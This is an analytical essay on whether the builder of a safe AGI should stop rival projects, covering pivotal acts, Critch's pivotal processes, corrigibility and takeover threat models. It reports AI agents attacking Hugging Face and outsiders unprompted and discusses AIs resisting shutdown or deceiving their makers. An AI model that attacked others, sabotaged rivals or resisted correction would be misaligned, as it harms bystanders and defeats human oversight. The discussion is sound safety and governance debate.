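# Should the builder of a safe AGI stop others from building an unsafe one?

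## Why one safe system does not remove the danger from others

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several American and Chinese companies are racing to build one, and some of the people leading that work fear that an AGI outside human control could lead to human extinction. Research on this danger is mostly about how a developer can make its own system safe. But even if one developer succeeds, some of the other companies and governments building AGI may be careless.

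Writers disagree about what the successful developer should do about the other projects. Some say it should use its system to shut them down. Others hold that it is responsible only for its own products. There are four positions between these: that many institutions should act together, that the world should build up its defences, that states should be responsible for prevention, and that developers should accept industry-wide agreements and rules.

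Suppose a company finishes a safe AGI in March, meaning one that reliably does what the company intends and does not seek power for itself against people's wishes. A rival project (any other company, state or group building AGI, hostile or not) is six months behind. Its managers have skimped on safety work, and the system they finish in September will pass their tests and then pursue aims that nobody gave it.

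In March the company has a system that can do research, write software and search for security holes at a scale no human staff could match, and for six months nobody else has anything like it. Having this system does not in itself change the rival's training run. The company can share its safety methods, but the rival can ignore them. The company can ask its own government for help, but that may not help much if the rival works abroad. It can also try to break into the rival's data centres and sabotage the project.

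A real company would know much less than this. It could be wrong about its own system, and it would have to guess at the state of its rival's. The rival's engineers might well say that their system is the safe one and the company's is unsafe.

The six months are the company's lead over the next most capable project. A lead matters more if AGI turns quickly into superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, because the first project to get there might then be impossible to catch. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (September 2026) instead defines superintelligence as an AI too clever for its creators to understand or control. Under that definition no superintelligence could be safe, but whether one could be is disputed.

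### The argument in steps

1. An unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe for humanity.
2. Making one AGI safe does not make any other AGI safe.
3. Other projects will keep building AGI, and some will build it unsafely, unless something stops them.
4. So someone must stop those projects, or the world must be able to withstand what they build.

The claim about catastrophe rests more on forecasts than on observation. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harm before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. Shah and colleagues prepare anyway because they see no fundamental barrier that would limit AI to human-level ability and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They also think AI systems that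 can do research could speed up the development of their successors, leaving little time to notice a problem and react.

Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, Hindustan Times reports. He is well placed to judge, but no measurement supports his estimate. The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence, though of a smaller danger. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, without being told to, and systems from several other developers have also attacked outsiders. These incidents show that capable systems already do damage nobody asked for. The damage so far has been far from catastrophic, and in one case an Anthropic model went ahead because it mistook the real internet for a simulated one.

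Making one AGI safe does not make the others safe, because alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developer intends, changes only the system it is applied to. Shah and colleagues list several safeguards against misuse that a developer can apply to its own model: training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and guarding its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Of the safeguards they list, only those grouped under societal readiness would help against someone else's model, for instance using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly enough that an attacker finds nothing to exploit.

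A developer's safe system can also become someone else's unsafe one if a thief takes the weights or the developer publishes them. The British government's AI Security Institute warns that users of models with published weights, called open-weight models, can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody can intervene. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the institute's phrase "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

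A model also does not have to lead the field to be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Better models existed at the time, but they did not protect Firefox from these attacks.

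The premise would be much weaker if safety methods turned out to be cheap and to work on every design, because other projects could then use the methods that worked for one developer. They would still have to choose to do so.

Whether other developers would keep building depends partly on why they are racing. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks too many of them simply want to race. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he rejects the common picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A reluctant racer needs only an assurance that the others will slow down too, while an eager one will go on until a law, a shortage or an attack prevents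 it.

Later events give some support to both readings. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slower race. Amodei argued that American developers would need a waiver from competition law, since a joint slowdown might otherwise count as collusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that any lab that wants to slow down can do so without permission. Donald Trump said that only China would win from a slowdown. Hindustan Times, which reports all of this, also describes deep mistrust between American and Chinese labs. Even if the three executives were sincere, the premise would still hold, because one capable project outside their agreement is enough to make it true.

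The conclusion follows from the premises, but it requires less than it may seem to. "Someone" need not be the developer, and making the world able to withstand an unsafe AGI would satisfy it as well as preventing one would. Most of the disagreement is about who should act and which of these they should aim for.

Some people want the first safe AGI to stop all other projects, the kind of step the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. They accept every premise and also claim that no defence would hold and that nobody else would act in time. Advocates of defence think defences could hold. They also qualify the premise about catastrophe, since an unsafe AGI might do only limited harm in a world already full of capable safe ones. Those who look to states, or to many institutions working together, accept the premises but deny that the developer is the only one able to act. Supporters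 of industry agreements dispute the premise that others will keep building. They think much of the building is a reaction to what others are building, and that a commitment each side can check would remove the reason for it.

People who think an AGI developer should govern only its own products object for one of two reasons. Some doubt that the danger is as great as the premise about catastrophe implies. Others can accept the whole argument that someone must act, but still deny that this duty ever falls on the company that built the safe system.

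### An obedient system and a trustworthy developer

A safe AGI, in the sense above, does what its developer intends, but the developer's intentions may not be good. The field's standard vocabulary makes this easy to miss. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (Shah et al.) defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. If a developer orders an obedient AGI to seize control of a country, neither definition applies, because the system is doing what its developer wants. Nor do the paper's other two categories, which are mistakes, meaning harms the system did not foresee, and structural risks, meaning harms that no change in a single person's behaviour would have prevented. The paper states that its list is not exhaustive, and the omission is understandable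 for a company planning its own safety work, but it is a large gap when the question is what that company may do to others.

Rivals may fear even a safe AGI because of who controls it. A viral post on the Chinese network WeChat, purportedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, likened Anthropic having superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The writer objected to the owner, so better alignment would not answer the objection. If anything, it would make matters worse, because a perfectly obedient system is most useful to the person who commands it. Tests can show that a system follows instructions, but not what instructions it will get or who will be giving them in five years.

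In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) expects the first AGIs to be built to follow instructions, partly because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Following instructions also looks like an easier target for engineers than good values, and it lets them correct errors as they go. Herd then considers what happens if every project solves alignment and nobody stops AGI from spreading. More and more people would command systems that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, one of those people would order a system to hide, build up its strength and attack, and whoever attacked first would probably win. The first attacker would tend to be the worst of the owners, because decent ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

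If that is right, the premise that one safe AGI does not make the others safe understates the danger, because even a world in which all AGIs are safe could end in disaster. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that its parts conflict, because if a first strike can win, an early developer could have used the same advantage to prevent all later AGIs, so stopping rivals cannot be so hard. The reply was that a successful attack can still be bloody, and that people with scruples will put it off for that reason. This seems a fair answer. The assumption that attack beats defence is weaker, since the essay asserts it more than it argues for it. Herd mentions the nuclear standoff as a partial counterexample, but cautions that it has had only nine participants.

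### What anyone could do about a rival project

The available measures range from ones that a rival can simply refuse to ones that leave it no say.

| Measure | Who acts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | The developer | Methods that work on other designs, and rivals willing to use them |
| Demonstrating the danger | The developer or independent testers | Evidence that convinces a sceptic without teaching anyone to build the dangerous system |
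| Hardening the world's defences | Developers, governments, owners of infrastructure | Enough time before the unsafe system arrives, and defences that keep pace with attacks |
| Helping or merging with a rival | Two developers | The rival's consent, and permission under competition law |
| Industry agreements | The leading developers | A way to check compliance, and few capable projects outside the deal |
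| Lobbying for law | Developers and their allies, then a legislature | Political support, and some reach over foreign projects |
| Denying chips | States that control the supply | Control over sales, smuggling and rented computing |
| Threats | A state, or a developer with a powerful AGI | Knowledge of what the rival is doing, and a believable means of punishing it |
| Sabotage | A state agency, or a developer with a powerful AGI | Access to the rival's systems, then lasting surveillance to prevent a restart |
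| Taking over government functions | A developer, or the few people who command its AGI | A system so far ahead that no state can resist it |

A developer that lobbies only persuades, but it is asking the state to compel others. Critics of the September appeals suspected self-interest for this reason. Sacks reads pleas for government intervention as requests for protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should write safety standards for the whole world.

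Denying chips is a coercive measure already in use. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) describes tighter American rules on renting computing capacity in Asia to Chinese firms. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result, and the article suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow from three to six months to about nine. This estimate is rough, because Western developers were also making their models harder to copy over the same period and the way the gap was measured changed. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index to use mostly private data, the gap between open-weight and closed models rose from 3 points to 12. Even a nine-month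 lag would only delay a rival's system.

Sabotage aims to prevent an unsafe AGI from being built. Herd doubts that an early AGI could do this cleanly, because it would have to hack into existing projects and then run elaborate surveillance to catch new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. Taking over the functions of government goes further, because it would put everyone under the developer's power, including people who have never built an AI system. The developer's intentions would then matter at least as much as the safety of its AGI.

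### The field in late 2026

No single developer's public models are far ahead of the rest. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed OpenAI's newest model just behind Anthropic's and just ahead of Google's, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI first on a different benchmark. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model on 3 December matched the best closed model of 93 days earlier. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private. For cyber capabilities alone, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag of six to seven months.

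## The case for using the first safe AGI to stop all other projects

When leads are this short, a developer that finishes a safe AGI cannot expect to be the only one with AGI for long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the developer must use its system to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one, and must do so while few others have AGI. He thinks it would have months, or a couple of years at best.

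Yudkowsky does not believe that any developer is on course to build a safe AGI, and most of his June 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, explains why. Because he expects everyone to die otherwise, he would accept an AGI that carried out the decisive task as long as the chance of it killing more than a billion people was below 50%. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller will weigh the harm of stopping rivals by force very differently.

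### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This excludes nearly everything, even curing cancer, which would leave the danger from AGI unchanged. A pivotal act has to settle whether AGI turns out well or drastically improve the odds that it does.

He pictures someone dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing but not pivotal. A joker that kept every ace in the deck forever would also transform the game, though not necessarily for the better.

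Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. An AI so confined that it can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance would leave every other AI project running as before. Its supporters may still call it pivotal, arguing that it will advance mathematics and that mathematics helps alignment research. He gives a similar warning about money meant for preventing extinction, since people can find some connection of this kind for almost any project. A researcher could spend the money on a paper about unemployed truck drivers, arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start arms races.

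"Pivotal" once also described disasters, such as an unaligned AI taking over the world. This caused confusion when people asked how hard pivotal acts were, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 Yudkowsky agreed to reserve the term for good outcomes and to call the disasters existential catastrophes.

Some people now use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years. Under the definition, a delay counts only if it comes with a way to use the extra years to reach a lasting solution. Sabotage that sets a rival back by two years would not be a pivotal act on its own.

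### Why milder measures would not be enough

*AGI Ruin* begins its argument with a time limit. GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build dangerous systems. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the first group can destroy the world, five more will be able to. If all the powerful groups held back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He and his allies have since turned to seeking a halt by treaty.

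He offers no data for these numbers, but the short lags between public models in late 2026 make them plausible. However, an AGI that sped up its owner's research could widen the gap.

Yudkowsky argues that a measure against unsafe AGI must work on every developer and keep working. A developer could avoid danger from its own AI by keeping it weak, but he compares this to building a sponge, which is also safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He dismisses public persuasion for the same reason. An AI that filled social media with well-informed arguments might improve the debate, but it would not stop a laboratory that ignored them. Even if it did, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

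A "pivotal weak act" is something a weak AI could do that would be enough to stop the other projects. Yudkowsky says that people have looked for one without success, and he is sure that none exists. People cannot stop the other projects themselves, because the groups running them are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. So the act needs a system that can find plans its makers could not have found.

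This makes the plan hard to supervise. *AGI Ruin* argues that the makers could not work out all the plan's effects in advance, because if people can fully follow a system's plans in some field, the system is weaker than people in that field. The makers also could not learn by trial and error, because the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt to destroy its chips.

A safe AGI in this role would be able to kill everyone, and it would stay safe only as long as its design kept working. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its safeguards are actively maintained.

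The weakest step in the argument goes from "people cannot do this now" to "this needs thinking beyond human ability". A developer with a million tireless AI workers, none cleverer than a good engineer, might do things that no existing organisation can. Large numbers of agents bring their own dangers, as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face suggests, but people could still follow what each worker was doing. The step also depends on politics staying the same. Governments that ignore a forecast of AGI might act once somebody shows them an AGI.

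### Destroying chips and copying researchers

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". Nobody could then train a rival AGI, at least until someone rebuilt the chip industry. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a proposal, and says it slightly overstates the amount. A system that did it would have to find hardware all over the world and leave everything else unharmed, which would make it needlessly hard to align.

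He also uses the example to test safety proposals, by asking whether a method could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He says many proposals fail because the system they produce is either too weak for the task or strong enough but no easier to align than before.

In a September 2021 conversation that he and Ngo later published, Yudkowsky said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it, because it too is politically unacceptable. The chip example lets him discuss the power required and truthfully deny that he plans to carry it out. But because he has kept the other act secret, nobody else can judge whether it really is easier or what it would do to bystanders. He treats the politics as a separate problem, although critics such as Andrew Critch consider it central. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares has taken up the question of legitimacy.

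Another of his examples involves no destruction. Suppose an AI can design microscopic machines, but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and it designs one without simulating a whole brain to test it. The makers then scan fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than a human brain.

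In one calendar day, each copy would do 10,000 days of thinking, or about 27 years. Together, the fifty copies would do almost 1,400 researcher-years of work a day. Each copy could do a century of alignment research in less than four days, and a company with a six-month lead could give each copy about 5,000 years.

However, only the copies' thinking would speed up. An hour-long computation would seem to them to take nearly fourteen months, so they would do much better at theory than at experiments with large AI systems. Nobody knows what fifty people would be like after several thousand years of this.

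The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they would not stop the careless rival from finishing its system in September. Yudkowsky counts the copying as pivotal because it would give researchers who had been racing against everyone else almost unlimited time. The company would then need a second step, using what the researchers had learned, to stop the rival or withstand what it built.

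### An AI limited to one task

If a single task would be decisive, a developer does not need an AGI that can be trusted with everything. The developer can look for a pivotal act that an AI could perform without doing certain other things, if that limit would make the AI much safer to build. Yudkowsky treats finding such an act as the central question for research on limited AI. Brain scanning is an example of what he is looking for, because the system has to understand tissue and instruments but does not need the detailed knowledge of human minds that would help it manipulate its operators.

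*AGI Ruin* distinguishes two aims for alignment. One is a "sovereign", an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection and so could safely act even if no one could stop it. The other is a "corrigible" AI, which does not fully share human values but lets people correct it and switch it off. An AI limited to one task is closer to the corrigible kind.

Yudkowsky thinks a sovereign is far too complicated for a first attempt. He gives a corrigible AI slightly better but still very poor odds, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. MIRI looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it, but did not find one.

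Such an AI would have to refrain from using dangerous abilities, since it could not simply lack them. Yudkowsky says that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones, although someone might build one that refuses to. He expects the first workable method to be 98% keeping the system away from dangerous subjects that the task does not need, and 2% getting it to think about the one subject it does need without coming up with a plan that kills everyone. Developers could also limit how much information the system considers at once, and raise the limit slowly, only as far as the task requires. He thinks these precautions would reduce the danger, but that even all of them together would not make the system safe.

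### Could a less dangerous AI do it?

Richard Ngo was more hopeful. *Practically a Book Review*, Scott Alexander's account of the 2021 conversation, places him on OpenAI's Futures team at the time. He suggested that the decisive task could be for an AI to do alignment research faster than people can. He argued that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, whereas developers could train an AI mainly to predict and solve problems. Such an AI might understand the world far better than people do without having plans of its own.

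Yudkowsky thought alignment research was the wrong task to choose. To do it, an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considers both more dangerous than designing microscopic machines. He also doubted that developers would get the understanding without the ability to act on it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* explains his view that a hard goal requires a powerful plan, and that it is difficult to specify a search for powerful plans that leaves out the ones that kill everyone. Having the AI only write the plan down does not help much, because a lethal design can still kill everyone if a person types it into the machine.

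The two came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without pursuing any aims in the world, since a computer can check a proof and the theorem need not be about anything on Earth. He said he would turn to this research at once if printing out a proof could save the world, but he knew of no such proof.

Yudkowsky thinks science is riskier because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and people have to judge the results. Ngo replied that an AI could have these abilities to a limited degree. It might plan well over a few hours but not over a week, because nobody had trained it to keep going that long. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000, so a limit in training may not hold when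 the AI is used.

Ngo also proposed a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could describe the real world to it as an imaginary situation. A careful developer could avoid this. Yudkowsky also worried that a plan that would manipulate its readers in the imaginary situation might manipulate the real people who read it, which is a harder problem to address.

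The history of AI gives Ngo some support. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he points out that several of the field's grand challenges were solved by systems much less general than people had thought necessary. In a second conversation with Ngo, published in February 2022, Yudkowsky conceded that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence of the same kind. He could not rule out an AI scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though it would surprise him. But developers have since trained systems to act as agents, so a developer that wanted the kind of AI Ngo described would have to deliberately avoid that training.

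Yudkowsky compares proposals like Ngo's to perpetual motion machines, because when he explains why one fails, people come back with a more complicated one. He believes they would see the common flaw if they worked through enough exercises, but he says he doesn't know which exercises to give them. This makes the central claim, that useful thinking is hard to separate from dangerous thinking, very difficult for anyone else to check.

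Ngo objected to the framing of the debate, saying that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". It requires a complete rescue plan before anyone knows what AGI will look like. He said a pessimist in the 1930s could have predicted that thirty years after the first atomic bomb, anyone would be able to build one in a back yard. That did not happen, and arms control became easier to plan once people knew how uranium enrichment worked. The supply of AI chips might offer a similar opportunity for control.

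Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow supply chain would help. He could believe that governments might contain AGI for seven years if they controlled all the training chips and if AGI were no more tempting to push further than a bomb is. But he thinks AGI is more tempting, because it produces more and more wealth as its owners make it more powerful, until at some unmarked point it destroys the world. At the rate OpenAI had measured in the past, better software would cut the hardware needed 44-fold in seven years. After another breakthrough in method, governments might have to keep track of individual chips.

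Soares, who moderated, thought the two men disagreed about whether general intelligence quickly makes an AI dangerous, and about how easily politics or harmless AI could end the danger. They mostly argued about the first question, but the second matters at least as much to a developer deciding what to do about its rivals.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, with Jermyn and other colleagues, proposes a milder use of AI in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is to have a language model predict what people would write in circumstances that the user describes. A user could give the model evidence that a researcher has just started a project and ask for the write-up from a year later. To predict the write-up, the model has to work out what the researcher would have found. This proposal resembles the fifty copied researchers, but it aims for work only slightly better than the best humans could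 do.

Hubinger and colleagues call this the safest known way to get such work from a language model, because prediction is a simple goal to train for. But they also describe potentially fatal dangers. A model asked for a brilliant paper might predict that the most likely author is a hostile AI, and write what that AI would write. Users can also specify only what an observer would see, so they can ask for a paper that everyone praises as a solution to alignment but cannot require that the solution be correct.

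Yudkowsky had objected to the general idea before this proposal appeared. He argued that a system that can predict the writing of deep thinkers must contain something that thinks as deeply as they do, so the predictor would be dangerous too. Even if the method works, a careless rival could ignore the research report and build an unsafe AGI anyway.

### The objection to the concept itself

Jan Kulveit, who also works on the risks of AI, would like people to stop using the term "pivotal act". He says it draws an artificial line between acts that save the world and acts that do not count, and nudges people towards heroic deeds. A nuclear power plant is safe mainly because it has many layers of protection, each keeping a failure from spreading. Armed men storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nobody would plan a plant's safety around that.

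He suspects the term "pivotal act" replaces a vague problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. As a challenge, he asks for examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years. He would rather look for forces that push in a good direction, such as profit, culture and useful technology. For instance, developers may come to want alignment because aligned systems work better. He does not claim this would be enough, but he thinks many such forces could turn events around without any single step that looks decisive at the time.

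One defender of the term replied that AGI is new, so the lack of precedents proves little. The defender added that people can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to recognize an exception to it, and that those who never make a specific plan may stay hopeful only because they never see one fail. Kulveit answered that he had claimed only that most safety comes from things other than heroic acts, and had not ruled such acts out.

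Another participant took a middle view: a plan may not need one decisive act, but its parts must together end the danger, and many plans that sound helpful would not do so even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking what safe outcome a plan leads to. His criticism of the term seems right, because anyone can ask this without assuming that a single actor must bring that outcome about.

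His power plant analogy is less convincing when applied to rivals. A plant's operators can add protection wherever they find a weakness, but a company with a safe AGI can't do the same inside a careless project six months behind it. It can build layers of defence around that project only from the outside and with the help of others.

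## The case for many institutions acting together

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the world must prevent an unsafe AGI, but thinks many institutions should do this together. In two posts from 2022, he denied that the company with the first safe AGI should shut down all other AGI projects. He also thought that a company planning to do so would cause harm long before it had an AGI.

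Critch had heard the opposite view from dozens of people. Some were half joking, but at least a dozen told him seriously that an AGI company should shut down the others by force. He uses "force" for anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Examples include hacking into a competitor to destroy its data, sending tiny robots to wreck its chips, threatening it until it closes, and flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to provoke legal action against it.

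### Why the developer need not be the one to act

Critch attacks an argument with two premises: a badly aligned AGI could cause extinction, and one will probably appear if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue. The argument concludes that this group should use its AGI to build weapons that can destroy the other groups' hardware.

He accepts both premises but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". If the world lets dangerous projects run, the world can also stop them, and the company's AGI does not have to.

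Critch expects a company to develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. The company can show them to influential people who have no stake in the race and had thought such abilities impossible or harmless. Some of these people will change their minds and help bring in rules. He does not want to leave all of this to governments, and expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure.

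This defeats the argument as written, but its supporters can repair it by adding their usual claim that nobody else would act in time. The disagreement is then about what outsiders would do after seeing a frightening demonstration. Critch wrote that there were many viable ways to regulate AI without one company doing all the work, and a reader asked him for three examples.

Another reader imagined a company that learns from its AGI that a careless rival is one day behind. No legislature acts in a day, so Critch's approach can help such a company only if the persuasion began much earlier. This is why he puts the demonstrations before AGI.

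### What the plan does to a company

Critch would accept destroying hardware, but only in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down AI that has escaped control, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which would do less collateral damage than explosives.

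He would therefore accept an attack on another country's AGI project, at least in an emergency, but he objects to AGI companies planning one. An AGI might be deceiving its makers in ways they do not understand, and it would be very dangerous to discover this when ordering it to invade other people's property. Other companies would also hear of the plan, for instance from staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and even their safety, and would take more risks to reach AGI first. Formal models of racing can help assess this effect.

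The plan would also damage the company from inside. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions. As the company grew, its staff would know each other less well and begin to suspect one another of wanting to abandon the plan. A new employee who doubted it might look like an outsider. If the company got a powerful system, the staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence.

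Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the second post, adds the chief executive's point of view. Employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is. One of them could walk out with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

Critch gives no cases of these predictions coming true. Armies and intelligence agencies employ many people who plan to sabotage others' property, and most of these organisations still cooperate with allies and keep discipline. But they have legal authority and long practice, which an AI company would lack. The comparison weakens his claim that such an organisation must go wrong, but supports his view that it matters who does the job.

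Some readers proposed compromises. One agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but thought that a well-meaning developer that found itself able to carry one out should do it. This reader reasoned that if the developer could destroy every competing project, the existing rules had evidently failed to prevent that, and others were probably close behind. Another reader suggested that a developer should first try to persuade governments, and use force only if AGI kept spreading. Someone replied that the developer would have to decide when to give up on governments, and might do so very early. Rivals would also have reason to fear a company with such a fallback plan, so the plan would not avoid the harm Critch describes.

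Another objection was that the company's attitude hardly matters, because a safe AGI that shared its makers' aims would talk them out of a bad pivotal act or into a necessary one. However, this advice would come too late to undo years of hiring and mistrust, and the company could rely on it only if it was right that its AGI was safe.

### An immune system built in pieces

In the second post, Critch distinguishes the result from the way people reach it. The world may need a "pivotal outcome", a change large enough to put it on a safe path. Critch calls the change a pivotal act if one institution imposes it, and a pivotal process if many institutions each bring about part of it.

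His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure. The system would also include a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. One company could design the emitters, another could build them, and states could install them in their own territory.

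Critch asks readers to assume that this outcome would be enough, but admits that the idea needs many more details before it would be. He thinks a process is safer than an act because it does not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier in practice, since nobody has to alarm others by preparing a drastic step alone or staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. But it would require a lot of coordination, and he does not claim that humanity will manage it.

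Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether AGIs with superhuman skill in security would have to rewrite the world's software. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" so that people could see how frightening such measures are. He said nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch specified it in more detail.

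Critch did not answer this in the discussion under his post. Yudkowsky is right that the emitters would need very extensive monitoring, because something has to decide which equipment is running a rogue AI. But he does not show that this monitoring would require a dictatorship, since each state could watch the computers on its own territory. The difficulty is that a state might refuse. Its neighbours could either leave a gap in the system or close it by force, which is the kind of act the process was supposed to avoid.

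One reader who had built secure hardware and software explained how to protect the monitoring computers by limiting what they accept, encrypting their messages and having people check every alarm. But he doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described anything a computer could look for. He also thought an emitter would amount to a missile with an unusual warhead, so a false alarm could lead to a strike on another country.

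Another reader described the problems with each way of designing a detector for rogue AI. An imprecise detector would either shut down computers everywhere or miss a rogue AI, depending on how readily it acts. A precise detector would have to stay accurate about systems its designers had never seen, unless people kept updating it, in which case a rogue AI could attack the updates. These problems affect any plan that relies on automatic detection, including one that a single developer carries out.

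Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes but did not want people to rule out pivotal acts. He argued that even if there was only a one in ten chance that the world would need a pivotal act, it would be better to have discussed it openly for years than to improvise it. He also worried that extra participants would slow the most careful project, and that flaws would be harder to see in a plan with many layers.

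He distinguished a policy that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. American regulators who blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic prevented harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing caused much more. Similarly, a developer that leaves its rivals alone may do nothing wrong and still be killed, along with everyone else, by a rival's unsafe AGI.

Bensinger thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2–5% chance it would be a pivotal process. One of his opponents in the discussion gave about the same odds to pivotal acts. Neither offered a calculation, and the numbers mostly reflect their different expectations of how AGI would arrive. Bensinger expected a sudden jump in ability that would leave little time for a process, while his opponent thought many small changes could add up.

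### The comparison with dangerous virus research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would lead to action. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. People have proposed many ways to regulate this work, and scientists have shown alarming results, yet the world has not banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to ban because its worst problems are hard to notice, whereas everyone knows what a plague looks like, and because no giant industry depends on making viruses more dangerous.

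Demonstrating AI's power also makes it more attractive to build. One reader expected impressive new abilities to add far more to the economic pressure to build more AI than to the case for rules. Another thought the comparison between AI and a dangerous virus was too pessimistic, because a virus threatens people much more than it threatens governments. An AI that could plainly overthrow a government would give every state a reason to act.

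Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be far simpler than agreeing on hardware-destroying weapons. Critch answered that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might side with Yudkowsky, but he still did not think it productive to give up on cooperation with mainstream institutions. He gives a reason to keep trying, but concedes a good deal about the odds of success.

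Wentworth later softened his position. He wrote that events over the following year had brought governments slightly closer to stopping AI work, and that he should lose some credit as a forecaster, though he still saw no sign of a ban.

Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed the costs of aiming for a pivotal act without comparing its chance of preventing extinction with the chance of getting the major governments to act together. To prefer the governments, Wentworth said, you have to believe either that their chances are not much worse, or that acting alone would be so bad that avoiding it is worth a higher risk of extinction. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act and ignoring the effects that intending it would have before the act took place. Wentworth said he had accounted for those effects, and that aiming to act alone still made success several orders of magnitude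 more likely.

He gave no estimate to support this claim, and it faces a serious objection. One reader asked what the company would do after melting the world's GPUs. Every government would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. To prevent that, the company might have to defeat their armies or, in effect, become a world government. Acting alone avoids negotiation at the start, but the company would still have to deal with every government afterwards, on much worse terms.

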